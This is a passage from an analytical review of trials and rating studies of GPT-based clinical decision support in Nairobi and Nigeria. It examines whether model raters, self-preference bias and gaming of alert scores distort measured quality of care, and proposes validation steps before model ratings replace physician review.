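The model's advice reduced unnecessary malaria tests, which is useful in the dry season, when malaria is rare. For the other two conditions, it led to more tests, which found almost no additional cases. The revised plans included 24 more anaemia tests, only one for a patient who had anaemia. Testing 24 patients chosen at random would have found two or three with anaemia. These numbers are too small to show that the advice did worse than chance, but there is no sign that it did better.

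The extra tests may still be worthwhile, since each cost about 50 US cents and an untreated infection can be serious. Abaluck and colleagues therefore draw no firm conclusion about the tests' value.

Treatment changed even less. Health workers would have given the wrong treatment for one of these conditions, or failed to treat it, in 7.4% of patient-condition pairs. The advice reduced this by 0.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.8. Most health workers had planned to treat only if a test was positive, which left less to correct. They also knew that their plans would not be carried out, so they faced no pressure from patients to prescribe.

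Health workers can misapply sound advice from the model. In one case, the advice was to make sure that the malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The health worker instead removed the test from the plan and kept the drug for the patient, who did have malaria.

The on-site physicians also missed conditions that the tests found. They ordered a test for only 4 of the 49 patients with anaemia and 3 of the 15 with a urinary tract infection. A reviewer who treated the physician's plan as the right answer would not have faulted a health worker for missing the same patients.

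Information missing from the notes explains part of the model's poor performance. Abaluck and colleagues replaced the history and examination in each health worker's note with the physician's version, kept the health worker's plan and asked the model for advice again. GPT-5 then classified each suggestion by whether it would bring the plan closer to the physician's. Helpful suggestions about tests rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and unhelpful ones fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Advice on prescriptions hardly changed. A model rater that reads the same incomplete history could also be misled, though nobody tested this.

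### Better notes in the Nairobi trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) followed patients after their visits. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinicians in Penda's network to work with or without a decision-support model based on GPT-4o, almost identical to the one in the 2025 Nairobi rating study. The main analysis covered 9,347 patients seen between April and July 2025.

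A panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged the quality of 2,000 notes. Clinicians who had the model got better ratings on all three questions, with adjusted odds ratios of 1.74 for an appropriate diagnosis, 1.68 for a comprehensive note and 1.71 for an appropriate treatment plan. If half of the notes written without the model had reached a given rating, an odds ratio of 1.7 would mean that 63% of the notes written with it did.

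It is unclear how well the raters could tell the two groups apart. Agweyu and colleagues removed the clinician's group from the summaries that the panel used to judge treatment failure, but they do not report doing so for the 2,000 notes. Even if they did, raters might have recognised the group from the text, because clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into their notes. Copying could also improve a note directly. For example, a clinician who accepted suggested advice for the patient would record a fuller plan, whether or not the patient heard the advice. Agweyu and colleagues also give no figure for agreement between raters.

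The outcomes that Agweyu and colleagues counted from prescriptions, diagnoses and follow-up show no comparable improvement.

| Outcome | Without model | With model | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct antibiotic decision in patients with fever | 46% | 42% | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Malaria drug given without a positive test | 24% | 20% | 0.76 (0.17 to 3.43) |
| New diagnosis of hypertension | 5.5% | 4.7% | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
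| Treatment started after that diagnosis | 23.5% | 17.4% | 0.68 (0.37 to 1.23) |
| Acute malnutrition diagnosed in young children | 36% | 38% | 0.91 (0.50 to 1.64) |
| Adult classed as at risk of type 2 diabetes | 54% | 50% | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.98) |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |

Some of these comparisons are too small to be informative. For instance, only 59 patients received a malaria drug. But the intervals for antibiotics and new diagnoses of hypertension have upper limits of 1.55 and 1.08, so an improvement as large as the 1.7 in the note ratings is unlikely for either. These are only part of primary care, and the model could have improved decisions about other problems that Agweyu and colleagues did not measure separately.

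The one significant difference, for diabetes risk, is hard to interpret. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the model identified more patients as already having diabetes, which would remove them from the at-risk group. Only about 5% to 6% of at-risk patients in each group were tested. The intervals also don't account for the number of outcomes compared.

Prescribing showed one sign of change. In an analysis planned after the trial, antibiotic spending was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the model, which itself cost 4 cents per patient. Agweyu and colleagues think clinicians may have chosen cheaper antibiotics, but lower spending does not show that patients received more appropriate drugs.

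Clinicians often did not act fully on the model's advice, which could explain part of the gap between notes and outcomes. The panel reviewed 1,000 of the model's red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it completely in 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The panel judged 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified.

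### Why a benefit remains possible

Treatment failure meant that the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants who did not know which group the clinician was in phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two panel members judged each reported event.

Treatment failure was slightly more common with the model, with 102 failures among 4,693 patients compared with 94 among 4,654 without it, a crude odds ratio of 1.08. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, which were large, the odds ratio was 0.77, in the model's favor. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the model group and 9% of those in the other group. If patients at clinics like Zimmerman were more likely to have a treatment failure, the crude comparison would make the model look worse than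 it was.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure comes from the adjusted odds, and the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the model. The adjustment is reasonable, but with fewer than 200 failures the result depends heavily on it.

Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the model. This adds less support than it seems to, because their statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so estimates for clinics with few failures will tend to favour the same side as the average.

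The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, but few changes to routine care halve the failure rate. With the trial's 80% chance of detecting a real effect and its allowance for similarity among each clinician's patients, detecting a fall from 2% to 1% requires about 7,000 patients before allowing for dropouts. Detecting a fall to 1.5% requires about 32,000, and detecting a fall to 1.8% requires about 220,000.

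Better treatment could easily have an effect that small. In the 2025 rating study, the share of visits in which physicians marked treatment errors was about 8 percentage points lower with decision support. If that improvement was real and one treatment error in 50 leads to a failure within two weeks, the model would prevent 1.6 failures per 1,000 patients. A trial would need about 350,000 patients to detect that difference. Agweyu and colleagues estimate the actual effect as between 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients and 1 more, so both 1.6 fewer failures and no effect fit their data well.

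Deaths and hospital admissions are less open to interpretation but even rarer. They affected 14 patients in the model group and 17 in the other, and the adjusted odds ratio could be anywhere from 0.30 to 1.94. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

The trial therefore makes a large short-term benefit unlikely, but the better note ratings may still reflect a real improvement. Two weeks is also too short to see most of the benefit of treating high blood pressure, which was behind much of the disagreement in Nigeria. More discouragingly, clinicians with the model did not diagnose or treat high blood pressure more often in the trial. But the two studies used different models and instructions, so this finding does not settle the dispute in Kano.

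### Choosing a reference standard

No single standard covers everything that people mean by quality of care.

| Reference standard | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Actor with a scripted illness | What the clinician asked, did and prescribed for a known condition | Illnesses that actors cannot imitate, and most care of children |
| Second examination by a physician | Symptoms and circumstances that the first clinician did not record | Conditions that both clinicians overlook, and plans better than the physician's own |
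| Laboratory test | Whether the patient had the condition, whatever anyone wrote | All other conditions, and whether treatment was worth its cost |
| Follow-up of patients | Whether patients recovered | Small effects on rare events, and benefits that take years |

Abaluck and colleagues published an example of the model's advice. A health worker planned to give naproxen, an anti-inflammatory drug that can raise blood pressure, to a woman with a problem in a leg joint. Her blood pressure was already 163/107. The model advised measuring it again and, if it was still high, starting or adjusting blood pressure treatment before giving the drug. It gave this advice even though its instructions described hypertension as a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease.

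An academic reviewer would probably rate a plan that followed this advice above the original. An on-site physician might see little benefit in it for a patient who came in about her leg and might not return for more tablets. Tests for malaria, infection and anaemia would not distinguish the two plans, and a telephone call after two weeks probably wouldn't either. Repeated blood pressure readings over several months would show whether she took the treatment and whether it worked.

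## When the same kind of model advises the clinician and grades the note

In the 2025 Nairobi study, OpenAI's GPT-4o provided decision support by commenting on the note while the clinician wrote it, and two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rated the finished note. On most measures, these two models found a larger improvement than physicians did. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be an effect of Goodhart's law, by which a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. Before the raters scored a note from the decision-support group, another language model had already checked it, and the clinician had often edited it in response.

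Ratings could rise for several reasons even if care doesn't improve. Clinicians may write down whatever the alerts mention. The adviser and the rater may make the same mistakes, or the rater may give higher scores to text that resembles a model's. Managers may also judge clinicians by a model's score, which gives clinicians a reason to write notes that score well. But the larger improvement in the model's ratings could also be real, if physicians' ratings were too noisy to show all of it.

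### The effect sizes

The table gives relative risk reductions, the proportion by which the rated error rate was lower with decision support, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Errors in | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 46.5% (42.5 to 50.2) | 46.4% (42.5 to 49.9) |
| Investigations | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 9.9% (6.8 to 12.9) | 13.7% (9.5 to 17.6) |
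| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 19.4% (15.5 to 23.2) | 16.4% (12.7 to 19.9) |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 21.5% (19.4 to 23.7) | 19.1% (17.1 to 21.1) |

The models' figures are close to the physicians' for investigations and diagnosis but well above them for history and treatment. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, but the physicians who rated the notes did not know that the study or the adviser existed.

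These intervals treat visits as independent, although only 106 clinicians saw the patients. Korom and colleagues therefore also fitted two kinds of regression model, which allow for similarity among visits to the same clinician and adjust for the clinic and for the patient's age, sex and insurance.

| Adjusted reduction | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History, modified Poisson | 27.8% | 42.9% | 42.8% |
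| History, estimating equations | 25.3% | 39.3% | 40.5% |
| Treatment, modified Poisson | 12.5% | 19.9% | 17.3% |
| Treatment, estimating equations | 12.2% | 12.8% | 11.7% |

The history gap appears with both methods, but the treatment gap disappears with one of them, probably because the methods weight clinicians differently. In the Poisson model, a clinician with 400 visits counts four times as much as one with 100. Generalised estimating equations give busy clinicians less extra weight, because each further visit to the same clinician adds less new information. The difference in weighting changes the results from the language models' ratings most, because the language models rated every visit, while physicians rated only a few dozen per clinician.

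So the near-identical treatment figures in the last row do not show that physicians and models would report the same reduction for the same visits. A fairer comparison would use the models' ratings of only the visits that physicians also rated. Until someone publishes that comparison, the size of the treatment gap remains uncertain.

### Noise could explain the treatment gap

A rater that makes random mistakes understates the difference between two groups. Suppose a very large panel of physicians would find treatment errors in 50% of visits without decision support and 40% of visits with it. A rater that matches the panel 74% of the time, the rough estimate for one Nairobi physician, reports errors in 74% of the visits where the panel finds them and 26% of the visits where it doesn't. That rater would report errors in 50% of visits without decision support and 0.74 × 40 + 0.26 × 60 = 45.2%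 of visits with it. A rater that matches the panel 87% of the time, the estimate for GPT-4.1, would report 50% and 42.6%.

| Rater | Without decision support | With decision support | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large panel | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Right 87% of the time | 50% | 42.6% | 15% |
| Right 74% of the time | 50% | 45.2% | 10% |

Neither individual rater favours either group. The more accurate one reports a reduction half as large again simply because fewer mistakes blur the difference.

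The same calculation can be applied to the actual figures, in which physicians marked treatment errors in about 57% of visits without decision support and 49% with it. If each physician matched the panel 74% of the time, the panel would have found errors in about 64% of visits without support and 49% with it. GPT-4.1's ratings should then show a reduction of about 19%, and o3's about 18%. The actual reductions were 21.5% and 19.1%. Given the wide interval around the physicians' figure, noise could account for nearly all of the unadjusted treatment gap.

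If noise explains the gap, all three figures are too low, and a large panel would report a reduction of about 24%. But if Goodhart's law explains it, the models' figures are too high, so a health system that saw only the gap could not tell whether to raise or lower its estimate.

The results for investigations also fit the noise explanation. GPT-4.1's ratings agreed with physicians' ratings slightly less than physicians' ratings agreed with each other, and they showed a slightly smaller reduction. o3's ratings agreed slightly more and showed a larger reduction. Diagnosis fits less well, because o3's ratings had the highest agreement but showed almost the same reduction as physicians' ratings. However, the physicians' interval for diagnosis is too wide for this to be strong evidence against that explanation.

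### Why the history gap is so large

Noise cannot explain the history gap in the same way. On history errors, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians only slightly more than they agreed with each other, and o3's kappa with physicians was not much higher, at 0.306. An advantage that small should make the reduction in the models' ratings only slightly larger than in the physicians' ratings, but it is about 15 percentage points larger.

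Physicians' harsher grading may be enough to explain the gap. The regression results imply that GPT-4.1 marked a history error in roughly 17% of visits without decision support and 9% with it, while physicians marked one in about 28% and 19%. The absolute reductions were about 8 points for GPT-4.1 and 9 for physicians. GPT-4.1's relative reduction is larger because it starts from a lower rate.

Marking extra notes in both groups makes the relative reduction smaller. If a rater marked every note that GPT-4.1 marks, plus 13% of the remaining notes in each group, that rater would report errors in about 28% and 21% of visits. The same change in care would then look like a 25% reduction instead of 46%. The reductions alone cannot show whether the physicians' extra marks were false alarms or real errors that GPT-4.1 missed.

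The other possible explanation for the gap is note length. At the start of the study, the median note was about 500 characters long with decision support and 400 without it. By the week of 10 March, shortly after Penda began pressing clinicians to act on alerts, the medians were 600 and 450. The form gives credit for fuller histories whether a physician or a model fills it in, so length could widen the gap only if it raised the models' ratings more than the physicians'.

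Researchers could test whether the model rates notes higher just for being longer by padding notes with repeated sentences and having both the model and physicians rate them. This is a better check than comparing only notes of equal length. A clinician who asks more questions has more answers to write down, so matching on length would remove real improvements in history-taking along with empty words.

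### Notes written for the adviser

GPT-4o's instructions for checking clinical notes were to assess their "completeness and consistency". The model ran whenever a clinician finished typing in an important field and moved on. The rating form scores notes on much the same qualities. A history gets a 3 if it leaves out two or more details of the main complaint, such as when it began or how severe it is, and a 2 if it misses the most important elements.

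In one visit, a mother brought in a ten-month-old with mouth sores and loose stools. The adviser returned a yellow alert because the note did not include how often the stools came or how large they were. The clinician added that the child passed a small, non-watery stool every four to six hours. The final note would be the same whether the clinician went back and asked the mother a new question, which would be better care, or only recorded an answer the mother had already given.

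Other edits clearly changed care. A clinician planned to give metronidazole, an antibiotic, to a toddler with diarrhoea and no sign of a parasite. After a red alert, the clinician removed the drug. The revised plan also specified how much rehydration fluid to give after each stool and recorded advice to keep breastfeeding. The change spared the child an antibiotic, but the clinician might have given the mother the breastfeeding advice anyway.

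The faults that physicians marked in the main study period, which came after the first month with the tool, suggest a mixture of better care and fuller notes.

| Fault | Without decision support | With decision support |
|---|---|---|
| Examination of relevant systems not documented | 45.2% | 34.3% |
| Key history details missing | 69.1% | 58.9% |
| Advice or follow-up plan missing | 62.6% | 55.4% |
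| Inappropriate medication | 59.4% | 52.3% |
| Main diagnosis likely incorrect | 26.5% | 23.2% |
| Relevant additional diagnosis missing | 26.7% | 27.0% |
| Wrong dose, frequency or duration | 13.7% | 14.1% |
| Unjustified tests | 13.9% | 15.8% |

The two largest falls are in faults that a clinician can correct by typing. But inappropriate medication also fell by seven points, and removing a drug from the plan changes what the patient receives. Missing additional diagnoses did not become rarer, which is also evidence against a purely cosmetic effect. The adviser was instructed to raise a red alert when a clinician failed to list an obvious problem such as anaemia, and adding the diagnosis takes seconds. If clinicians had mainly been writing to meet the model's criteria, this fault should have become less common.

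Clinicians with decision support also spent longer on each visit, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. They may have used the extra time to ask questions, examine the patient or type. One clinician complained that the tool took a lot of time because it required adequate documentation of history and examination.

The comparison group's notes also grew, from about 400 to 490 characters. Half of the clinicians in each clinic had the adviser, and one of them reported a "ripple effect" on the notes of colleagues without it. Such a spillover would make the measured difference between the groups too small, whether it spread better care or only fuller documentation.

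Physicians and the model read the same notes, so their agreement can't rule out that ratings rose only because the documentation improved. The later randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues is a reason to take this problem seriously, because notes improved but measured outcomes showed no comparable change.

### The "left in red" score

Penda also used the adviser's output to manage clinicians. A red alert appeared as a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge but could dismiss without changing the plan. After any edit, the adviser ran again and returned a new colour. A visit was "left in red" if the last response in any category was red.

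In the comparison group, the adviser stored its responses without showing them, so Penda could calculate the same score for everyone. In the first month, the score was only slightly lower for clinicians who could see the alerts. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts, found them generally sound and decided to push clinicians to use the tool more. They told each clinician with decision support their "left in red" rate and which tenth of their peers they fell into. Colleagues coached them weekly, and managers recognised those who used the tool well.

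The rate fell from 35–40% to 20% in the decision-support group and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. The best tenth of clinicians reached zero. Those with the highest rates got worse again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect these clinicians had stopped engaging with the tool.

Physicians' ratings show how well the colours tracked quality. The table groups visits by the adviser's last response in each category and gives the share that physicians rated as having an error in that category.

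| Errors in | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Investigations | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The treatment colours are informative, but not enough to judge a single visit. Physicians found an error in about two-thirds of red visits, but also in a third of green visits. Halving the score also does not halve the errors. If 20 of every 100 visits moved from red to yellow on treatment and had the usual error rate for yellow visits, there would be about three fewer errors per 100 visits.

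For investigations, the colours did not predict physician-rated errors. Few visits ended in red, so the error rate for red visits is imprecise, but yellow and green visits also had nearly the same rate. This may be partly because the adviser raised alerts about unnecessary tests as well as missing ones, while the physicians' form gave an unnecessary test a 3, which does not count as an error. A clinician could improve the score by cancelling unnecessary tests, a real saving for the patient, without changing the rated error rate.

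A clinician under pressure to lower the score can treat patients better, write more or run the note through the model again. Because a model's answers vary between runs, a small edit may clear an alert by chance. If each trivial edit had a 20% chance of turning a red alert yellow, three edits would clear about half of alerts. Nobody has reported that clinicians in Nairobi did this, but anyone who publishes rankings should check how often colours change after edits that don't change the plan.

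The timing of the improvement doesn't show whether care got better or only the scores did. In the first month, physicians' ratings implied reductions of 16.7% for history, 6.4% for diagnosis and 4.3% for treatment. After coaching and rankings began, the reductions were 31.8%, 16.0% and 12.7%. The larger reductions could come from more clinicians acting on good advice or from more clinicians writing notes that the model would score highly.

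The share of visits in which the adviser's first response was red in at least one category fell from 45% to 35% with decision support, and stayed at 45% to 50% without it. For treatment alone, the fall was 10 to 15 points. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes before any alert appeared. The clinicians may also have learned to word their notes in ways that avoid red responses.

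The stored responses can be used to check whether clinicians cleared alerts by rewording notes or by correcting mistakes. If they reworded notes, green visits in the decision-support group should contain more physician-rated errors than green visits in the comparison group, whose clinicians never saw a colour. If they corrected mistakes, the error rates for green visits should be the same in both groups. The published error rates by colour combine the groups, so they don't show which happened.

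### Mistakes that the adviser and the rater share

Models from one developer may have learned from similar data, and Li and colleagues warn that a model rater can fail in the same ways as the system it evaluates. When that system advises clinicians, a mistake that both models make can worsen care while raising the note's score.

Suppose that in 10 of every 100 visits, the advising model wrongly objects to a treatment that is standard in Kenya, and in five of those visits the clinician follows its advice and gives the patient a worse treatment. A rating model that made the same mistake would count 10 errors without decision support and five with it, so errors in these visits would appear to halve. A physician who knew the local standard would count none without decision support and five with it.

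Penda's instructions to the adviser show how local such mistakes can be. They note that Zefcolin is a brand of cough syrup and not a cephalosporin, a type of antibiotic with a similar name. They also list the antibiotics Kenyan clinicians should choose first for urinary infections. A rater without these notes could mark the cough syrup as a needless antibiotic. That mistake would affect both groups, but it would bias the comparison if the adviser also made it and persuaded clinicians to stop prescribing the syrup.

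One clinician's complaint about Kenyan guidelines concerned meningitis, heart attack and hypertensive emergency. Another kept getting red alerts for injected drugs even after documenting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

Penda's safety reports describe more serious errors that the adviser missed. Staff filed 12 reports during the study, and in three of them the adviser had failed to suggest a safer alternative. One involved a wrong diagnosis of peptic ulcer in a child, another a drug unsuitable for the first three months of pregnancy, and the third a positive test for *H. pylori*, a stomach infection, that the clinician missed. Giving these three notes to GPT-4.1 and o3 would quickly test whether the raters miss the same errors. Three cases are too few to estimate how often that happens, but a health system could build a larger set from its own incident reports.

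### Self-preference

Self-preference is a model's tendency to score text from itself or similar models higher than its quality warrants. Philipp and colleagues measured it by having five models answer their German flashcard questions and later rate all the answers. For each answer, they compared a model's rating with the average rating from models in other families.

Four of the five models marked their own answers correct more often than unrelated raters did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, did so less often, by 4.4 points. When the rater was a different model from the same family, it also marked answers correct more often than unrelated raters did in five of six comparisons, by 4.0 to 11.5 points. In the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite marked answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash correct less often, by 6.2 points.

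This comparison controls for the quality of the answer but not for the rater's leniency. A model that marks all answers correct more readily than other models do would seem to favour itself. Subtracting its extra leniency towards unrelated models' answers would correct for this. The answers were also single words or short terms, which leaves little style for a model to recognise. A model that has learned something false will both give the wrong answer and accept it, so much of the apparent favouritism may come from the model repeating its own mistakes.

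In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, the model raters inflated scores for every model, related or not, so general leniency explained what looked like favouritism. Gemma 3, for example, gave answers from Gemma 2 an average of 3.80, compared with 2.95 from physicians.

*CLExEval* (2026) has the same difficulty. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model, scored its own clinical reasoning at 0.882, while other models scored it at 0.786. GPT-4o mini gave itself 0.907, against 0.856 from the others. The paper calls the first gap severe and the second moderate. But GPT-4o mini passed nearly half of the responses that reviewers had agreed were failures, so it was a lenient rater in any case.

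People can favour their own group more strongly than models do. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* reports odds ratios for raters giving higher scores to responses from their own group, which is the same model family for a model and other people for a person. The odds ratio was 2.65 for human raters, 1.66 for Gemini, 1.23 for GPT-5, 1.05 for GPT-OSS and 0.79 for MedGemma, which tended to give its own family lower scores. If half of other responses got a high score, GPT-5 would give one to 55% of its own family's responses, and people would give one to 73% of human responses. The human responses may also have been better, and an odds ratio alone cannot separate that from favouritism.

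Some models prefer model-written text in general. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, open-weight models rating German clinical text preferred model-written text to text written by people. They also missed 10% of the major or critical errors that clinicians had flagged. Choosing a rater from another developer would not remove a general preference for model-written text.

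Hiding who wrote a text may not help either. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, GPT-4o ranked unlabelled answers from itself and two medical models, and its ratings differed markedly from those of four medical professionals. The paper suggests that GPT-4o may have recognised its own output, but this is a hypothesis about one model.

A rater's bias toward model-like prose probably had little effect on the Nairobi result. In the examples that Korom and colleagues print, the notes have the clinicians' own abbreviations and misspellings both before and after the alerts. And in Nigeria, GPT-5's ratings showed no significant reduction in harm in plans that health workers had revised on an OpenAI model's advice. The risk of bias is greater where clinicians paste in suggestions or an AI scribe drafts the note, because the rater is then grading text that a model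 wrote.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something different about who will find the improvement, and where.

| Test | Models are less noisy raters | Adviser and rater share mistakes | Clinicians only write more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate raters from other developers | Same reduction | Smaller reduction | Same reduction |
| Errors the adviser never mentioned | Models still report more of any improvement | Models' extra reduction disappears | Little improvement by any rater |
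| Physician panel checks the model in each group | Model misses errors equally often in both | Model misses more with decision support | Model misses errors equally often in both |
| Recording of the visit | Clinicians did more for patients | Some changes made care worse | Clinicians did the same as before |

Philipp and colleagues recommend choosing raters from a different family than the models being tested. For the first test, the new rater has to be as accurate as the old one, because a noisier rater's scores would show a smaller reduction even if the family connection had no effect. Models from different developers can also make the same mistakes, as they did in the South African study, so an unchanged result would weaken the explanation but not rule it out.

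A crossed design would be stronger. A health system could give some clinicians an adviser from OpenAI and others one from Google, and have a model from each developer rate all the notes. Suppose the OpenAI rater's scores showed reductions of 20% with the OpenAI adviser and 15% with Google's, while the Google rater's scores showed 16% and 19%. Each rater's scores would then show a larger reduction for its own developer's adviser. Only a link between adviser and rater would explain this pattern, because a better adviser would produce larger reductions on both raters' scores, and a less noisy rater would show larger reductions for both advisers.

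For the second test, the researcher should use what the adviser wrote in each visit rather than its instructions. For example, its general instructions on treatment contain little about follow-up, but individual alerts included advice on what to teach a child's carer. Penda stored the adviser's responses for both groups, so a reader could sort the errors in every visit by whether the adviser raised them. The reader should use the adviser's first response, because later ones depend on what the clinician changed after seeing an alert.

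Separate physician checks in each group are the most important of these tests, because overall agreement can hide the problem. Suppose half of the visits in both groups contain an error. The model marks 80% of the errors in the comparison group but only 65% in the decision-support group, where clinicians have reworded the notes, and it wrongly marks 10% of sound visits in both. Its ratings then give error rates of 45% and 37.5%, a 17% reduction, although care has not changed. Korom and colleagues report agreement only for the two groups together.

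A single physician per note is a poor reference standard for this check. Suppose, as in the noise example, that the physician matches the panel 74% of the time and the model matches it 87% of the time, and that the panel finds errors in 50% of the comparison group's notes but 40% of the decision-support group's. The model would confirm 68% of the errors that physicians marked in the comparison group, and only 61% in the decision-support group. The model is equally accurate in both groups, but real errors are rarer in the decision-support group, so a larger share of the physicians' marks there are mistakes, which the model is right not to confirm. If three or more physicians read each note, fewer such mistakes would survive a majority vote, and any remaining difference between the groups would be better evidence that the adviser had changed what the rater misses.

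## Validation steps before model ratings replace physician review

Before a health system replaces physician review with model ratings of visit notes, it has to show that the ratings are good enough for a particular purpose in its own clinics, and few have tried. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 healthcare studies of model raters. Thirteen studies involved no human experts, and the rest had a median of three experts. Only one rater had reached routine use, and no study tested whether ratings stayed stable over time.

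The closest real examples cover only part of physician quality review. Penda ranks clinicians by the alerts from its own adviser. *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project* describes models that were trained on clinicians' ratings of discharge summaries and then scored a much larger set of unrated summaries.

Buckley and colleagues give a five-step protocol for setting up a model rater on a new clinical task. Li, Akhtar and colleagues propose MedJUDGE, a framework that sorts uses into three tiers by risk to patients. They put quality checks of clinical documentation in the middle tier, where a person must verify the output before any clinical use. By that standard, a model can work alongside physician reviewers but not replace them. They acknowledge that the framework's numerical thresholds are starting points that nobody has yet tested on clinical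 tasks.

### Fix the use, then write the form

Ratings that are reliable enough for comparing two clinics may be far too unreliable for disciplining one clinician. The health system should therefore start by writing down who will use the ratings, for what decision, and what the ratings should measure. "Quality" is too vague to test, so the health system should choose a specific measure, such as the share of visits in which a panel of local family physicians would find a treatment error in the note.

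Stating whether a rating measures documentation or care helps prevent people from using a rating validated only for documentation to judge care. Shah and colleagues limited their Hyperscribe scoring forms to how faithfully a note captured the visit. They left out clinical decisions because the software documents care and does not diagnose.

The definition should also specify which version of the note counts, because the first and last versions can give rather different accounts of the same visit. Korom and colleagues report that some Penda clinicians were used to writing up medication after the patient had gone to collect it. An adviser's alerts also prompt further edits.

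The next step is to write the scoring form, with an example for every score. In Nairobi, three physician investigators agreed on such examples, and the raters also trained by video call and could ask questions at regular office hours. A pilot on a few dozen notes will show which items physicians interpret differently. If the wording of those items isn't fixed before the validation, confusion about the form will be counted as model error.

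When a form adds up points, good writing can make up for a dangerous mistake. Bokov and colleagues prevented this with a rule. An AI opinion that contained a clinically important invented fact scored 0 out of 3 for accuracy, and no more than 1 on any criterion that depended on that fact. A form for visit notes could similarly cap the treatment score when the clinician prescribes a drug the patient is allergic to. It should also offer "cannot tell from the note" as an answer, so that raters don't have to guess.

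Scoring forms can also reward generic text. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the opening words of test cases and had their trained rater, PrecepTron, score its answers. On all four diagnostic cases, GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the available points from about 40 words or fewer of case text. They suspect that such forms give credit for good guesses. A health system can check for this by including a few pilot notes with the patient's particulars removed. If stock phrases such as "return if symptoms worsen" earn a high score, the form needs rewriting.

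### Draw the validation sample

The core of the validation sample should be drawn at random from all the visits the model will rate, including those on night shifts and those with three-line notes. If someone picks tidy or interesting notes instead, the measured accuracy will not hold in ordinary use. Three physicians reading 400 notes each, at five minutes a note, would need 100 hours in total.

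A random sample will contain few serious errors. If 2% of visits have one, a sample of 400 will include about eight. The health system should add serious and rare cases from incident reports, unplanned returns, hospital admissions, and test results that do not fit the recorded diagnosis.

The health system must not use the model's own low scores to choose these extra cases. Choosing cases in which models disagree with the clinician, as Rouillard and colleagues did, finds errors efficiently but cannot show how many errors the models miss. The health system should also record how it chose each case so that it can keep the extra cases from inflating its estimate of the overall error rate.

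Some of the rated visits will be used to adjust the prompt or train the model, and the rest should stay untouched until one final test. Buckley and colleagues split their data by case, so that no case appeared in both sets. With visit notes, all of a patient's visits should stay in the same set, and preferably all of a clinician's, or the model may be tested on a writing style it has already learned. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an unfit model will pass by luck. If each unfit version has a 5% chance of passing, someone who tries ten has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one pass.

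### Independent ratings before a consensus

At least three physicians who know local practice, and preferably five, should rate each visit without seeing one another's scores or the model's. If they discuss the visit first, the most senior or most confident physician may decide the score, and the health system can't measure how well physicians agree when they work alone.

After scoring the notes separately, the physicians discuss their disagreements and settle on a score, while the original scores stay on file. Rouillard and colleagues used the same order for diagnoses, with two specialists studying each case separately and then meeting to agree. Some disagreements will remain after discussion, and Li, Akhtar and colleagues advise treating these as real clinical uncertainty rather than forcing a consensus. The model should not then lose marks for giving a score that some of the physicians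 defend.

The Spearman–Brown formula is a better guide to how many physicians to recruit than the rule Li, Akhtar and colleagues suggest, which is to add physicians until each new one changes the agreement statistic by less than 0.05. Their rule shows when the estimate has settled, but agreement can settle at a very low level. By the formula, at roughly the level of agreement on treatment errors in Nairobi, the average of three physicians' ratings has a reliability of 0.46 and the average of five has 0.59. Where that is too low, adding physicians or making the form clearer will help more than adding visits.

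### Set pass marks before seeing the results

The health system should set its pass marks before anyone sees the model's scores. Otherwise, people will be tempted to accept whatever the model achieved. Each criterion needs its own pass marks because an average over the whole form could hide a weakness. In the discharge summary project, the models did well on actions for the family doctor but worse on medication changes, where a mistake may do more harm.

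For each criterion, validation should measure how well the model agrees with the physician panel compared with a physician held out of the panel, how far its error rate is from the panel's, how often it raises false alarms, and how many serious errors it misses. Missed serious errors need a separate count because high average agreement can hide them. If 10 visits in 1,000 contain a dangerous error, a model that misses all 10 and gets everything else right still agrees with the panel 99% of the time.

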